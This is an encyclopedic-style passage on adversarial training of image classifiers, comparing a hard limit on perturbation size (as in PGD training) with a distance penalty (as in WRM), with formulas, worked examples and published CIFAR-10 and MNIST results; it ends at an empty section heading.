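# Adversarial training with a hard limit or a distance penalty on the perturbation

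## Worst-case training and the two ways to limit the adversary

Adversarial training is a way to train a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs do not alter its answers. Ordinary training uses the examples unchanged. In adversarial training, before each step, an algorithm searches for a slightly changed version of a training example on which the model does badly, and the model then learns from that version. Much of the work on the method concerns image classifiers, which are programs, now usually neural networks, that assign a picture one label from a fixed list.

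The search must be limited, because an algorithm free to change a picture at will could turn a cat into a dog, and a model that still answered "cat" would then be wrong. A hard limit rules out any change larger than a fixed size. A penalty allows changes of any size but subtracts more from the search's objective as the change grows, so large changes rarely improve the objective overall.

### A changed photograph

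*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical example. Inception v3, a neural network that classifies photographs, correctly labels a picture of a dog as a curly-coated retriever, but adding a faint pattern to the picture makes the network label it a microwave.

A computer stores such a photograph as a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. If x is the original list, the changed picture is x + δ, where δ is the perturbation. The size of δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. The ℓ∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single number. The retriever's perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 0.7. Inception v3 takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels,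 or 268,203 numbers, so a perturbation of that size, spread evenly, would change each number by about 0.0014, roughly a third of the step between neighbouring shades in an ordinary 8-bit image.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offer an explanation of why small perturbations can have large effects. In a weighted sum of d inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, moving every input by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by ε × m × d. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, while the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε. Goodfellow et al. argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them.

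The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared fitted perturbations with random noise on pictures of handwritten digits in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that named adversarial examples. Perturbations fitted to a small network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel, reduced its accuracy on those pictures to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hard for a person to read, but about half were still classified correctly. Training on pictures with random noise is thus a poor substitute for training on pictures with worst-case perturbations.

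### Loss, risk and accuracy

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters, the many internal numbers that determine its answers, written collectively as θ. The loss measures how bad an answer is on one example. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The empirical risk is the average loss over the training examples, and ordinary training lowers it by many small adjustments of θ. A model with a tiny empirical risk can still fail on inputs very close to the training examples, since the average covers only the examples themselves. The worst-case risk accounts for these nearby inputs by averaging the loss after an adversary has changed the inputs as harmfully as its limits allow. "Adversary" here means the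 search for bad perturbations, and an attack is a particular algorithm that carries it out.

Two image datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST has 60,000 greyscale training images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 is harder. It has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes including aeroplanes, cats and trucks (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

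Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test pictures that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. This figure is hard to interpret without the norm and size of the perturbations, because a model that withstands attacks limited in one norm may fail under attacks limited in another. On CIFAR-10, a common ℓ∞ limit is 8/255 and a common ℓ2 limit is 0.5. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a picture by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

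Measured robust accuracy also depends on the quality of the attack. An attack can miss a harmful perturbation, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. To reduce this problem, Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack, described in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks without tuning their settings to the model under test. Two of them increase the loss by repeated gradient steps with automatic step sizes, a third looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

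Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One MNIST model fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. A well-known CIFAR-10 model from the 2017 work of Mądry and colleagues, described below, had a clean accuracy of 87.14%, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack has since become a standard test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the AutoAttack figure for each of its models, of which there were more than 120 according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

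### The two objectives

In words, adversarial training looks for the model whose average loss is lowest after the adversary has done its worst to every training example. The hard-constrained version is

minimise over θ:  (1/n) Σᵢ max { loss(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε }

and the soft-constrained, or penalised, version is

minimise over θ:  (1/n) Σᵢ max { loss(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) − γ‖δᵢ‖² }.

There are n training examples, each a picture xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ, and Σᵢ sums over them. The adversary chooses a separate perturbation δᵢ for each picture and leaves the label unchanged. The bars ‖ ‖ denote the chosen norm. In the first line, the colon means "subject to", so the adversary may choose any δᵢ whose length is at most the radius ε, without penalty. In the second line, it may choose a δᵢ of any length, but γ times the squared length is subtracted from its gain, where γ > 0 is the penalty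 weight.

Both lines describe a game in which the learner first commits to θ and the adversary, knowing θ, then picks the perturbations. This order favours the adversary, because perturbations chosen before the model was known could do no more harm and would usually do less. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the inner maximisation, with the model fixed, as the task of attacking a network, and the outer minimisation as the task of training one that resists attack. In practice, a training program alternates between the two. It finds perturbations for the current θ, adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures, and then searches again, because the old perturbations no longer suit the new model.

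A larger ε allows the adversary larger perturbations, whereas a larger γ discourages them. Suppose that near some picture the loss rises by 4 for each unit of distance in the worst direction. At γ = 2 the adversary's best move is a distance of 1, which raises the loss by 4 and incurs a penalty of 2. At γ = 20 its best move is only 0.1, which raises the loss by 0.4 and incurs a penalty of 0.2. As γ grows further, the perturbations shrink towards zero and the objective approaches the empirical risk. As γ approaches zero, the penalty on distance disappears. Because the penalty grows with the square of the distance, it is tiny for the first small movement and increases more with each further one. A penalised adversary will therefore shift nearly every picture a little, but will move a picture far only where the loss climbs steeply enough to outweigh the penalty.

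The Lagrangian, a standard tool of optimisation, replaces a limit with a penalty. Instead of maximising a gain within the limit, one maximises the gain minus a fixed multiple of the amount used. Similarly, a town short of water can ration each household or charge by the litre. With the right price, the town as a whole may use no more than it would under the ration, but a household with a large garden will pay to use more than its neighbours. Penalised training likewise moves some pictures further than others, because γ is the same for all of them while their losses rise at different rates. If a second picture's loss rises by only 1 per unit of distance, the adversary at γ = 2 moves it by 0.25, a quarter as far as the first. Under a hard limit, it would move both pictures by the full ε.

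### From penalty to limit and back

Mądry and colleagues trace worst-case objectives to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote in 1939 and 1945 about decisions that minimise the maximum risk. The problem of adversarial examples dates from 2013, and the first method for finding them used a penalty.

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest perturbation that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. This constrained problem is hard because the set of pictures to which a network gives a certain label has no simple shape. So they instead minimised the sum of the perturbation's size, multiplied by a constant c, and the loss with respect to the wrong label. They tried different values of c until the result was a close picture with that label. They called this a "penalty function method" and noted that it would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), which for neural networks it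 generally is not. They used it to make the image network AlexNet label a series of pictures as ostriches. Carlini and Wagner later restated the method in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) with a penalty on the squared ℓ2 distance, as in the training objective above. These attacks, however, used the penalty against an already trained model and could set its weight separately for each picture.

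Szegedy and colleagues also tried adding adversarial examples to the training data. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size that used only weight decay, a standard method for reducing overfitting. The test digits were unchanged, so the experiment showed better ordinary accuracy but did not measure resistance to attack. The search for adversarial examples was also too slow for wide use.

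Goodfellow and colleagues removed that obstacle in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method. It computes once how the loss responds to each number in the picture, then moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is a hard limit in the ℓ∞ norm, and the method reaches it in a single step. Goodfellow's team trained an MNIST network on the average of its losses on clean and perturbed digits. Its error on examples made by the same method at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, which confirms that the gain came from the direction of the perturbations.

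Mądry and colleagues found that with a large ε, a network trained against the one-step method could fit the narrow set of images that method produces and remain defenceless against a multi-step attack. They replaced the one-step method with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and, whenever a step leaves the permitted ball, returns to the nearest point in it. That point is easy to compute. Their MNIST network had a clean accuracy of 98.8% and kept 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding robust accuracy was 45.8%, which they described as far from satisfactory. Even so, the hard ball with a multi-step attack became the usual form of adversarial training, and the most robust models in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation were variations on it.

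Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi brought the penalty into training in the same year, 2017, in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. They began with a limit on how far the data may move on average, found the resulting problem intractable for deep networks, and replaced the limit with a penalty. They saw the hard ball as the special case, and described the objective of Mądry and colleagues as "a constrained version of the penalty problem". They preferred the penalty because, if the loss is smooth and the penalty weight γ is large enough, the adversary's search has a single peak, and a simple algorithm can find the true worst perturbation. A fixed ball does not in general guarantee this. Their training procedure, WRM, took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about as long as the other adversarial methods of the time.

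A γ large enough to give that assurance also weakens the adversary. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, contend that for neural networks, a γ large enough to guarantee a single peak barely changes the pictures, so the model learns little more than it would from ordinary training. At the smaller values that make the adversary dangerous, the penalised search has many peaks, as the hard-limit search does, and is no longer easy to compute. Whether the trade-off they describe between easy computation and protection always holds, and how much a penalised model can still gain, depends on what changes when a penalty replaces the hard limit.

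## The hard-constrained version: the worst loss inside a fixed ball

Under a hard limit, the adversary's search for one picture x with label y is

maximise over δ:  loss(θ; x + δ, y)  subject to  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The permitted perturbations form a ball, which is round in the ℓ2 norm and a cube in the ℓ∞ norm. It is a cube in the ℓ∞ norm because each pixel value can independently rise or fall by up to ε. Most published experiments use the ℓ∞ norm.

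### One training step

A training program takes a small batch of pictures and picks a starting perturbation for each one. Mądry and colleagues draw it at random from inside the ball, so that the search starts from a new point each time training returns to the same picture. The program then computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture's pixel values, and takes a step of fixed size α in the direction that should increase the loss most.

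That direction also depends on the norm. If the loss were exactly linear nearby, a step s would raise it by g · s. The best step of ℓ2 length α would then be αg/‖g‖₂, which points along the gradient. If instead each number could change by at most α, the best step would be α × sign(g), which moves every number by the full α, up or down. For the gradient (3, −4, 0.1), the ℓ2 direction is roughly (0.6, −0.8, 0.02), while the ℓ∞ direction is (1, −1, 1). The third number hardly affects the loss, but the ℓ∞ limit applies to each number separately, so it moves as far as the others. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gives one formula for every ℓp norm. It raises the size of each entry of g to the power q − 1, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, keeps the entry's sign, and rescales the result. The power is 1 for p = 2, so the gradient keeps its direction, and 0 for p = ∞, so only the signs remain.

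If a step leaves the ball, the program projects the perturbation back onto it. Both projections take one line:

ℓ∞:  replace each entry δⱼ by min(ε, max(−ε, δⱼ))

ℓ2:  replace δ by δ × min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂)

Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, an entry that has reached 9/255 goes back to 8/255, and entries within the limit don't change. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.8 has every entry multiplied by 0.625, which reduces its length to 0.5 and keeps its direction.

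The program also clips every number in x + δ to the valid range, here 0 to 1, so that the result is a real picture. A black pixel, for example, can only become lighter. Clipping keeps the picture inside the ball, because x lies in the valid range and clipping never increases the distance to a point in that range.

The program repeats the gradient step, the projection and the clipping a fixed number of times. Mądry's team used 40 steps of size 0.01 with a radius of 0.3 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they used 7 steps of size 2 with a radius of 8, measured on the 0-to-255 scale. Seven such steps cover a distance of 14, enough to reach any face of the cube from its centre but not to cross from one face to the opposite one. The program then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the last perturbed picture and adjusts the model as in ordinary training. Each search step needs a forward and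 a backward pass through the network, about the same work as an ordinary update, so training with seven steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Why the model learns from the final point

The worst perturbation changes when θ changes, but the program treats the final δ as a constant when it computes the gradient for θ. Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as a maximum, justifies this.

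Let φ(θ) be the largest loss over all δ in a set S. Suppose that S is compact, as a closed ball is, and that the loss has a gradient in θ which varies continuously with both θ and δ. Then φ has a slope in every direction h, and

φ′(θ; h) = max over all worst perturbations δ* of  h · ∇θ loss(θ; x + δ*, y).

If there is only one worst perturbation δ*, this reduces to

∇φ(θ) = ∇θ loss(θ; x + δ*, y).

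The gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to θ is the ordinary gradient of the loss, with the perturbation held fixed at its worst-case value δ*. We can ignore how δ* changes with θ because δ* already maximizes the loss within the ball, so re-optimizing it after a tiny change in θ barely increases the loss.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ and loss (θ + δ)², with δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 2 the worst choice is δ = 1, and the gradient with respect to θ, holding δ at 1, is 2 × (2 + 1) = 6. The worst-case loss is (|θ| + 1)², whose slope at θ = 2 is also 6. The gradient at the unperturbed input would have been only 4.

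Mądry's team draw a stronger corollary, that a step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, even if other perturbations are equally bad. This can fail when perturbations tie. In the same example at θ = 0, both δ = 1 and δ = −1 are worst, with a loss of 1. The gradient at δ = 1 is 2, so the program lowers θ. If it lowers θ to −0.1, the worst-case loss rises to 1.21 because the adversary switches to δ = −1. Their proof shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, which does not imply that it falls in the opposite direction. The mistake matters little here because θ = 0 was already the best value, but in a network with many parameters, such ties can occur at points where the worst-case loss could still be reduced.

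Real networks break two further conditions of the theorem. Most contain parts whose output has kinks, where no gradient exists. Mądry and colleagues set this aside, arguing that the kinks fill no volume and that training will practically never land on one. The more serious problem is that the theorem requires the highest point in the ball, while PGD stops at a local maximum, which is only higher than the points around it. They answer that the theorem still applies to a smaller region S′ of the ball in which the point found is the highest. The update then makes progress against an adversary confined to S′, but is not guaranteed to make progress against one that can use the rest of the ball.

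A true worst-case risk close to zero would guarantee that no permitted perturbation of a training image could do much harm. Training with PGD doesn't provide this guarantee, because the loss at the points PGD finds is only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and training can reduce that bound without reducing the worst-case loss.

### Why finding the true worst point is hard

Gradient ascent reliably finds the maximum of a concave function, one whose value midway between any two points is at least the average of its values at those points. A network's loss is not a concave function of the picture. Mądry's team ran PGD from many random starting points around the same picture and found many separate peaks, about as far apart as random points in the ball. Along the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle, which concavity rules out.

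Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, explain why success in ordinary training is little evidence that the adversary can find the worst perturbation. Training a network is also a non-convex minimization problem, but the network usually has far more parameters than it needs, which makes good solutions easy to reach. The adversary lacks this surplus because it can adjust only the pixel values of one image.

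Finding the largest loss exactly is NP-hard for some networks, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for many other problems for which nobody has found one. Sinha and colleagues prove this for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, when each input number can vary between a lower and an upper bound. The ℓ∞ ball is a special case of these bounds.

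The proof uses earlier work by Katz and colleagues on verifying networks. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. Katz's group showed how to translate such a list into a ReLU network so that some permitted input pushes the output over a threshold exactly when a satisfying assignment exists. Computing the largest possible output and comparing it with the threshold would therefore solve 3-SAT.

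The lemma rules out an efficient method that works for every ReLU network, unless all those other problems are easy too. But it requires only one hard network for each such list, and the problem may be much easier for networks trained on photographs. The proof does not cover networks with smooth units in place of ReLUs, but smooth units do not make the loss concave within a ball of given size.

Mądry's team argue that the search is manageable in practice. They restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several test pictures and found that the peaks in the loss, though far apart, had nearly the same height, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find points with much higher loss than PGD does. They concede that an isolated, much higher peak could exist that gradient methods would miss.

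Their MNIST results show that the effort put into the attack still matters. The trained network classified 93.2% of test digits correctly under a 40-step attack from a single start. With 100 steps and 20 starts per digit, the figure fell to 89.3%, so the longer search fooled the network on about four more digits in every hundred. The peaks may have similar heights on average, but a small difference in loss is enough to change the network's answer on a digit it only just gets right.

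### The first results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The MNIST network, small by later standards, had two convolutional layers, which scan the picture with 32 and 64 learned filters, and one layer of 1,024 units. When trained on clean digits, it scored 99.2% on clean digits but only 6.4% against the one-step fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3. PGD training lowered the clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

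Mądry and colleagues could partly see how the network achieved this from its first layer, where training had switched off all but three of the 32 filters. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so the layer acted as a set of thresholds that ignored changes to any pixel well below the cut-off. This works for handwritten digits because their pixels are mostly either black or white. It also depends on the radius, and accuracy dropped sharply for attacks slightly larger than the 0.3 used in training. Building the same thresholds into a network by hand, without adversarial training, gave no protection against PGD.

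There is no such shortcut for photographs. On CIFAR-10, the team compared two versions of a ResNet, a standard type of image network, one with layers ten times as wide as the other. They trained each version separately on clean pictures, on pictures from the one-step method, and on pictures from 7-step PGD, then tested the resulting networks with ε = 8/255.

| Network | Trained on | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
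|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | clean pictures | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | one-step perturbations | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD perturbations | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | clean pictures | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | one-step perturbations | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD perturbations | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13 points in the narrow network and 8 in the wide one, so extra width reduced the loss of clean accuracy more than it raised robustness. The smallest MNIST networks could learn to classify clean digits well, but when the team trained them against PGD, they gave the same answer for every digit.

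An attacker without access to the network did less damage. Mądry's team used PGD to perturb inputs against an independently trained copy of the wide network, and the original still classified 64.2% of them correctly.

### When the search is too weak

The networks trained on one-step perturbations did better on those perturbations than on clean pictures, and failed completely against PGD. Researchers now call this failure catastrophic overfitting. It is a clear case of training that reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss without reducing the worst-case loss itself. One-step training remains attractive because it takes much less computation, and *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) examines how it fails.

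They took a network that had collapsed after training at 8/255 and attacked it with one-step perturbations of many sizes. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to answer correctly at about the distance of its training perturbations, but not at some distances closer to the original picture. A hard limit of 8/255 is supposed to cover every smaller change too, but a one-step search tries only one point, usually at the edge of the ball.

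Before each batch, their remedy estimates the curvature of the loss from earlier gradients, shortens the maximum step when the curvature is high, and then draws a random step size up to that maximum for every number in the picture. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, a network trained with the plain one-step method had an accuracy of 36.54% on clean images and 0.42% under AutoAttack at 8/255. With the varying steps, the same type of network reached 84.88% and 35.54%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the accuracy under AutoAttack rose from zero to 18.56%.

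The published algorithm clips its pictures to the valid pixel range but does not project them back onto the ball. With a random start of up to ε and a step of up to 2ε, a pixel value in a training picture can change by up to 3ε. The hard limit still applies to the attack used in testing, but training no longer strictly enforces it.

The problem is milder when the radius is small. Mądry and colleagues note that the loss is often close to linear within a small enough ball, so the one-step method finds points near those PGD would find.

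### One radius for every picture

The same ε applies to every picture, although some pictures lie much closer to another class than others. If two pictures with different labels differ by at most 12/255 in each number, their balls overlap at ε = 8/255, and the picture halfway between them belongs to both. Any label the model gives that picture is wrong for at least one of the two balls. Pictures farther apart cause no such contradiction, but the model must still fit its decision boundary, the border between regions with different labels, around a whole cube for each picture instead of a point. Such a boundary needs a larger network, which is consistent with the results for the narrow and wide ResNets, and it may generalise less well to new pictures.

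The radius also has an upper limit, because an adversary who may change every pixel value by just over 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey. Mądry's team use this to dismiss an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which was measured only against a one-step attack.

Researchers disagree about what to do with pictures near the decision boundary. Some give these pictures more weight in training, reasoning that an attacker will flip them first. Others train on them with smaller perturbations because they think a full-sized ball there distorts the boundary for little benefit. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested the question on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network. They trained it with PGD at 8/255 and picked out the pictures that it classified correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 could flip. For these pictures they then cut the training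 perturbation to 0.8/255, or removed it.

Robust accuracy hardly changed, and clean accuracy improved when they chose the smaller perturbation well. When they made the same reduction for the remaining pictures, robust accuracy fell heavily. So for pictures that the model can barely classify correctly under perturbations a tenth as large, training at the full radius seems to lower clean accuracy without improving robustness. If such pictures were only a small part of the training set, the lack of any loss in robustness would be less surprising, but that would not explain the gain in clean accuracy.

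The full method in *Robust Alignment* combines a reduced, fixed radius for pictures near the boundary with an additional loss term. It perturbs two randomly cropped or flipped versions of a picture and blends them. The additional term trains the network to match its output for the blend to the same blend of its outputs for the unperturbed versions. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD training of a ResNet-18 gave 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. The full method gave 83.69% and 47.94%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, clean accuracy rose from 56.56% to 58.53% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.02% to 25.65%. Together, the two changes improved both accuracies modestly on each dataset.

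Published scores do not settle the wider dispute over whether to give more weight to pictures near the boundary or to limit their perturbations. Wang, Ye and colleagues collected results for several methods on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. Of the methods that give these pictures more weight, GAIRAT had 17.54% accuracy under AutoAttack and MAIL had 22.44%. Of those that limit the perturbations, MMA had 18.40% and HAT had 23.75%. The methods differ in many other ways, and the figures come from different papers, so the scores vary more within each group than between the groups.

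### Weighing clean pictures against perturbed ones

Plain PGD training uses only perturbed pictures, so nothing in its objective directly rewards a correct answer on clean ones. Many variants add a second setting to control that balance. *Generalist++* puts several of them into one formula:

clean loss + β × (perturbed loss − clean loss).

With β = 0 this is ordinary training. With β = 1 the clean terms cancel, leaving PGD training. With β = ½ the two losses count equally, as they did in the early experiments of Goodfellow's team.

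TRADES, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, replaces the difference in brackets with a measure of disagreement. Teymourian and colleagues describe it as a term that keeps the network's output for a perturbed picture close to its output for the clean one. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two lists of probabilities p and q by the sum Σ p × log(p/q) and is zero when the lists are the same. If a network gives a cat picture the probabilities 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and a perturbation changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. The correct label appears only in the clean loss, so the second term penalizes a change in the network's output even when the clean output was wrong.

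This term penalises changes in the model's output, not the size of the perturbation. The adversary in TRADES searches the same hard ball of radius ε. A perturbation at the edge of the ball adds nothing to the objective if it leaves the output unchanged, and even a tiny one adds a lot if it changes the output. In the penalised version of adversarial training, a larger γ restrains the adversary, whereas a larger β in TRADES leaves the ball unchanged and makes the learner give more weight to output changes inside it.

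In the experiments of Wang, Ye and colleagues on CIFAR-10, TRADES gave slightly more robustness than PGD training but noticeably lower clean accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES had a clean accuracy of 79.67%, 3.25 points lower than with PGD training, and an accuracy of 47.62% under AutoAttack, 0.88 points higher. A larger network, WideResNet-28-10, showed a similar tradeoff, with 85.35% clean accuracy and 51.88% under AutoAttack for TRADES, against 87.49% and 50.96% for PGD training. The larger network did not show this tradeoff on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, where TRADES gave it 3.35 points more clean accuracy than PGD training and nearly the same robustness.

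A fixed weight such as β has no natural unit, and the right value changes from one dataset to the next. Robey and colleagues replace it with a requirement that a user can state directly. They look for the model with the lowest worst-case risk among all models whose average loss on clean pictures is at most c:

minimise the worst-case risk  subject to  average clean loss ≤ c.

The cap c applies to the clean loss. The perturbation has its own limit, the hard ball, as before.

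To solve this, Robey and colleagues add ν × (clean loss − c) to the worst-case risk and adjust ν during training. It starts at zero. After each pass through the data, ν rises if the clean loss is above the cap c and falls if it is below, but never drops under zero. The clean loss is high early in training, so ν grows and gives the clean loss more weight. Once the model meets the cap, ν shrinks and training focuses more on the worst-case risk. Under assumptions about the flexibility of the model and the amount of data, they prove that the cap also holds on new pictures, up to an error that shrinks as the training set grows. One of these assumptions is that the worst-case risk on the training set approximates its value on new data. They acknowledge that whether this is true for deep networks is still an open research question.

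They also sample a perturbation from the ball at random, with higher probability where the loss is higher, instead of searching for the single worst one. In practice, they add random noise to the gradient before each of PGD's usual sign steps. PGD will often miss the worst point, so the sampling is meant to cover the high-loss parts of the ball more evenly.

They tested the method, called DALE, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and ε = 8/255. In some further runs they held ν fixed.

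| Training method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| DALE, cap 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, cap 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, cap 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE, ν fixed at 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| DALE, ν fixed at 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

Loosening the cap on the clean loss lowers clean accuracy and raises robustness, as intended. With a cap of 0.8, the network beat PGD training and TRADES on both measures. Robey and colleagues credit the automatic adjustment of ν for their strong results, and no run with a fixed weight matched the 51.7% of the loosest cap. But the run with ν fixed at 0.1 beat the adjusted run with a cap of 0.5 on both measures, so a well-chosen constant can do as well over part of the range, and some of the improvement over PGD may come from the random search. Robustness was also measured with 20-step PGD, a weaker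 test than AutoAttack. In the 2026 experiments of Wang, Ye and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES scored 51.88% under a 100-step PGD attack and 47.62% under AutoAttack, a larger gap than most of the differences in this table.

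## The penalised version: paying for distance

For a picture x with label y, let z be the changed picture, x + δ. The highest value that a penalised adversary can reach, after paying a price of γ‖z − x‖² for the move, is

φ_γ(θ; x) = max over z of { loss(θ; z, y) − γ‖z − x‖² }.

Sinha and colleagues call this the robust surrogate because it replaces the ordinary loss in their training method, WRM. Distance here means ℓ2 distance, the usual choice for a penalty.

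The adversary can always leave the picture unchanged and incur no penalty, so the surrogate is never below the ordinary loss. For the same reason, the adversary moves a picture a distance r only if this raises the loss by at least γr². If the loss near some picture can rise by at most 3, then at γ = 12 the adversary moves that picture no further than 0.5. The penalty therefore implies a radius for each picture, which varies between pictures and isn't set in advance.

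The surrogate is a Moreau envelope, with a maximum in place of the usual minimum because the adversary maximises. Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023), in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat it as a regularised approximation of the loss. The approximation becomes more accurate as γ grows, and it inherits some smoothness from the squared distance.

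### Where the adversary stops

At the best point z*, a tiny further move in any direction changes the loss and the price by the same amount. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture is ∇loss(z*), and the gradient of the price is 2γ(z* − x). Setting them equal gives the stopping condition

z* − x = ∇loss(z*) / (2γ).

The adversary moves each picture until moving it further would add more to the penalty than to the loss. At distance r, the penalty grows at a rate of 2γr, so the adversary stops where the slope of the loss equals 2γr. The distance moved is therefore that slope divided by 2γ. If the slope never exceeds G, no picture moves further than G/(2γ).

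The condition applies to the slope at the end of the move. In the one-parameter model with loss (θ + δ)², now with θ = 1 and γ = 2, the adversary stops at δ = 1, where the slope is 4 and the condition holds. The slope at δ = 0 is only 2, and using it would give a move of 2/4 = 0.5, which is too short because the slope rises along the way. At δ = 1 the loss is 4 and the penalty is 2, so the surrogate is 2, twice the ordinary loss of 1.

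When γ is large, the moves are short and the slope hardly changes along them. The surrogate is then approximately

loss(x) + ‖∇loss(x)‖² / (4γ),

whereas the worst loss in a small ball of radius ε is approximately loss(x) + ε‖∇loss(x)‖. If the loss is twice as steep at one picture as at another, a hard-limited adversary gains twice as much there and a penalised one gains four times as much. Penalised training therefore concentrates more on pictures where the loss is steep.

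### When the search has a single peak

The stopping condition can hold at several points, some of them only local peaks. Whether this happens depends on how sharply the loss curves. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most L times the distance between two pictures:

‖∇loss(z) − ∇loss(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖.

Then the loss curves upwards by at most L in any direction. The price curves upwards by exactly 2γ in every direction, and the adversary subtracts it, so the difference has a curvature of at most L − 2γ. If h(z) stands for loss(z) − γ‖z − x‖², a second-order expansion gives, for any two points,

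h(z′) ≤ h(z) + ∇h(z) · (z′ − z) − (γ − L/2)‖z′ − z‖².

When γ > L/2, the last term is negative and h is strongly concave. The gradient of h is zero at z*, so h is lower at every other point by at least (γ − L/2) times the squared distance from z*. This makes z* the only maximum and the only point where gradient ascent can stop. A hard ball restricts the search without adding curvature, so any local maxima the loss has inside the ball remain.

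Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ ≥ L, while Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues require a penalty weight above L/2. The thresholds differ because the distance penalties are scaled differently. Sinha's team allow any distance penalty whose curvature is at least 1. For a penalty with curvature exactly 1, such as ½‖z − x‖², the weight γ has to match the full value of L. The plain squared distance has curvature 2, so half that weight is enough. Sinha's team used the plain squared distance in their experiments, so γ ≥ L is stricter than necessary there.

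In the one-parameter example L is 2, so the threshold is γ = 1. When γ is below 1, the loss grows faster than the penalty, and an adversary free to choose any δ can push the surrogate to infinity. With real images the pixel range prevents this, but the best point may then lie at the edge of the range, where the stopping condition need not hold for the pixels that have reached their limit.

L also depends on the model. For a linear classifier with weights w and the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, L is ‖w‖²/4. Doubling the weights quadruples the γ needed. A penalty that guarantees a single peak at the start of training can lose that guarantee later because the weights have grown.

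### Why the network must be smooth

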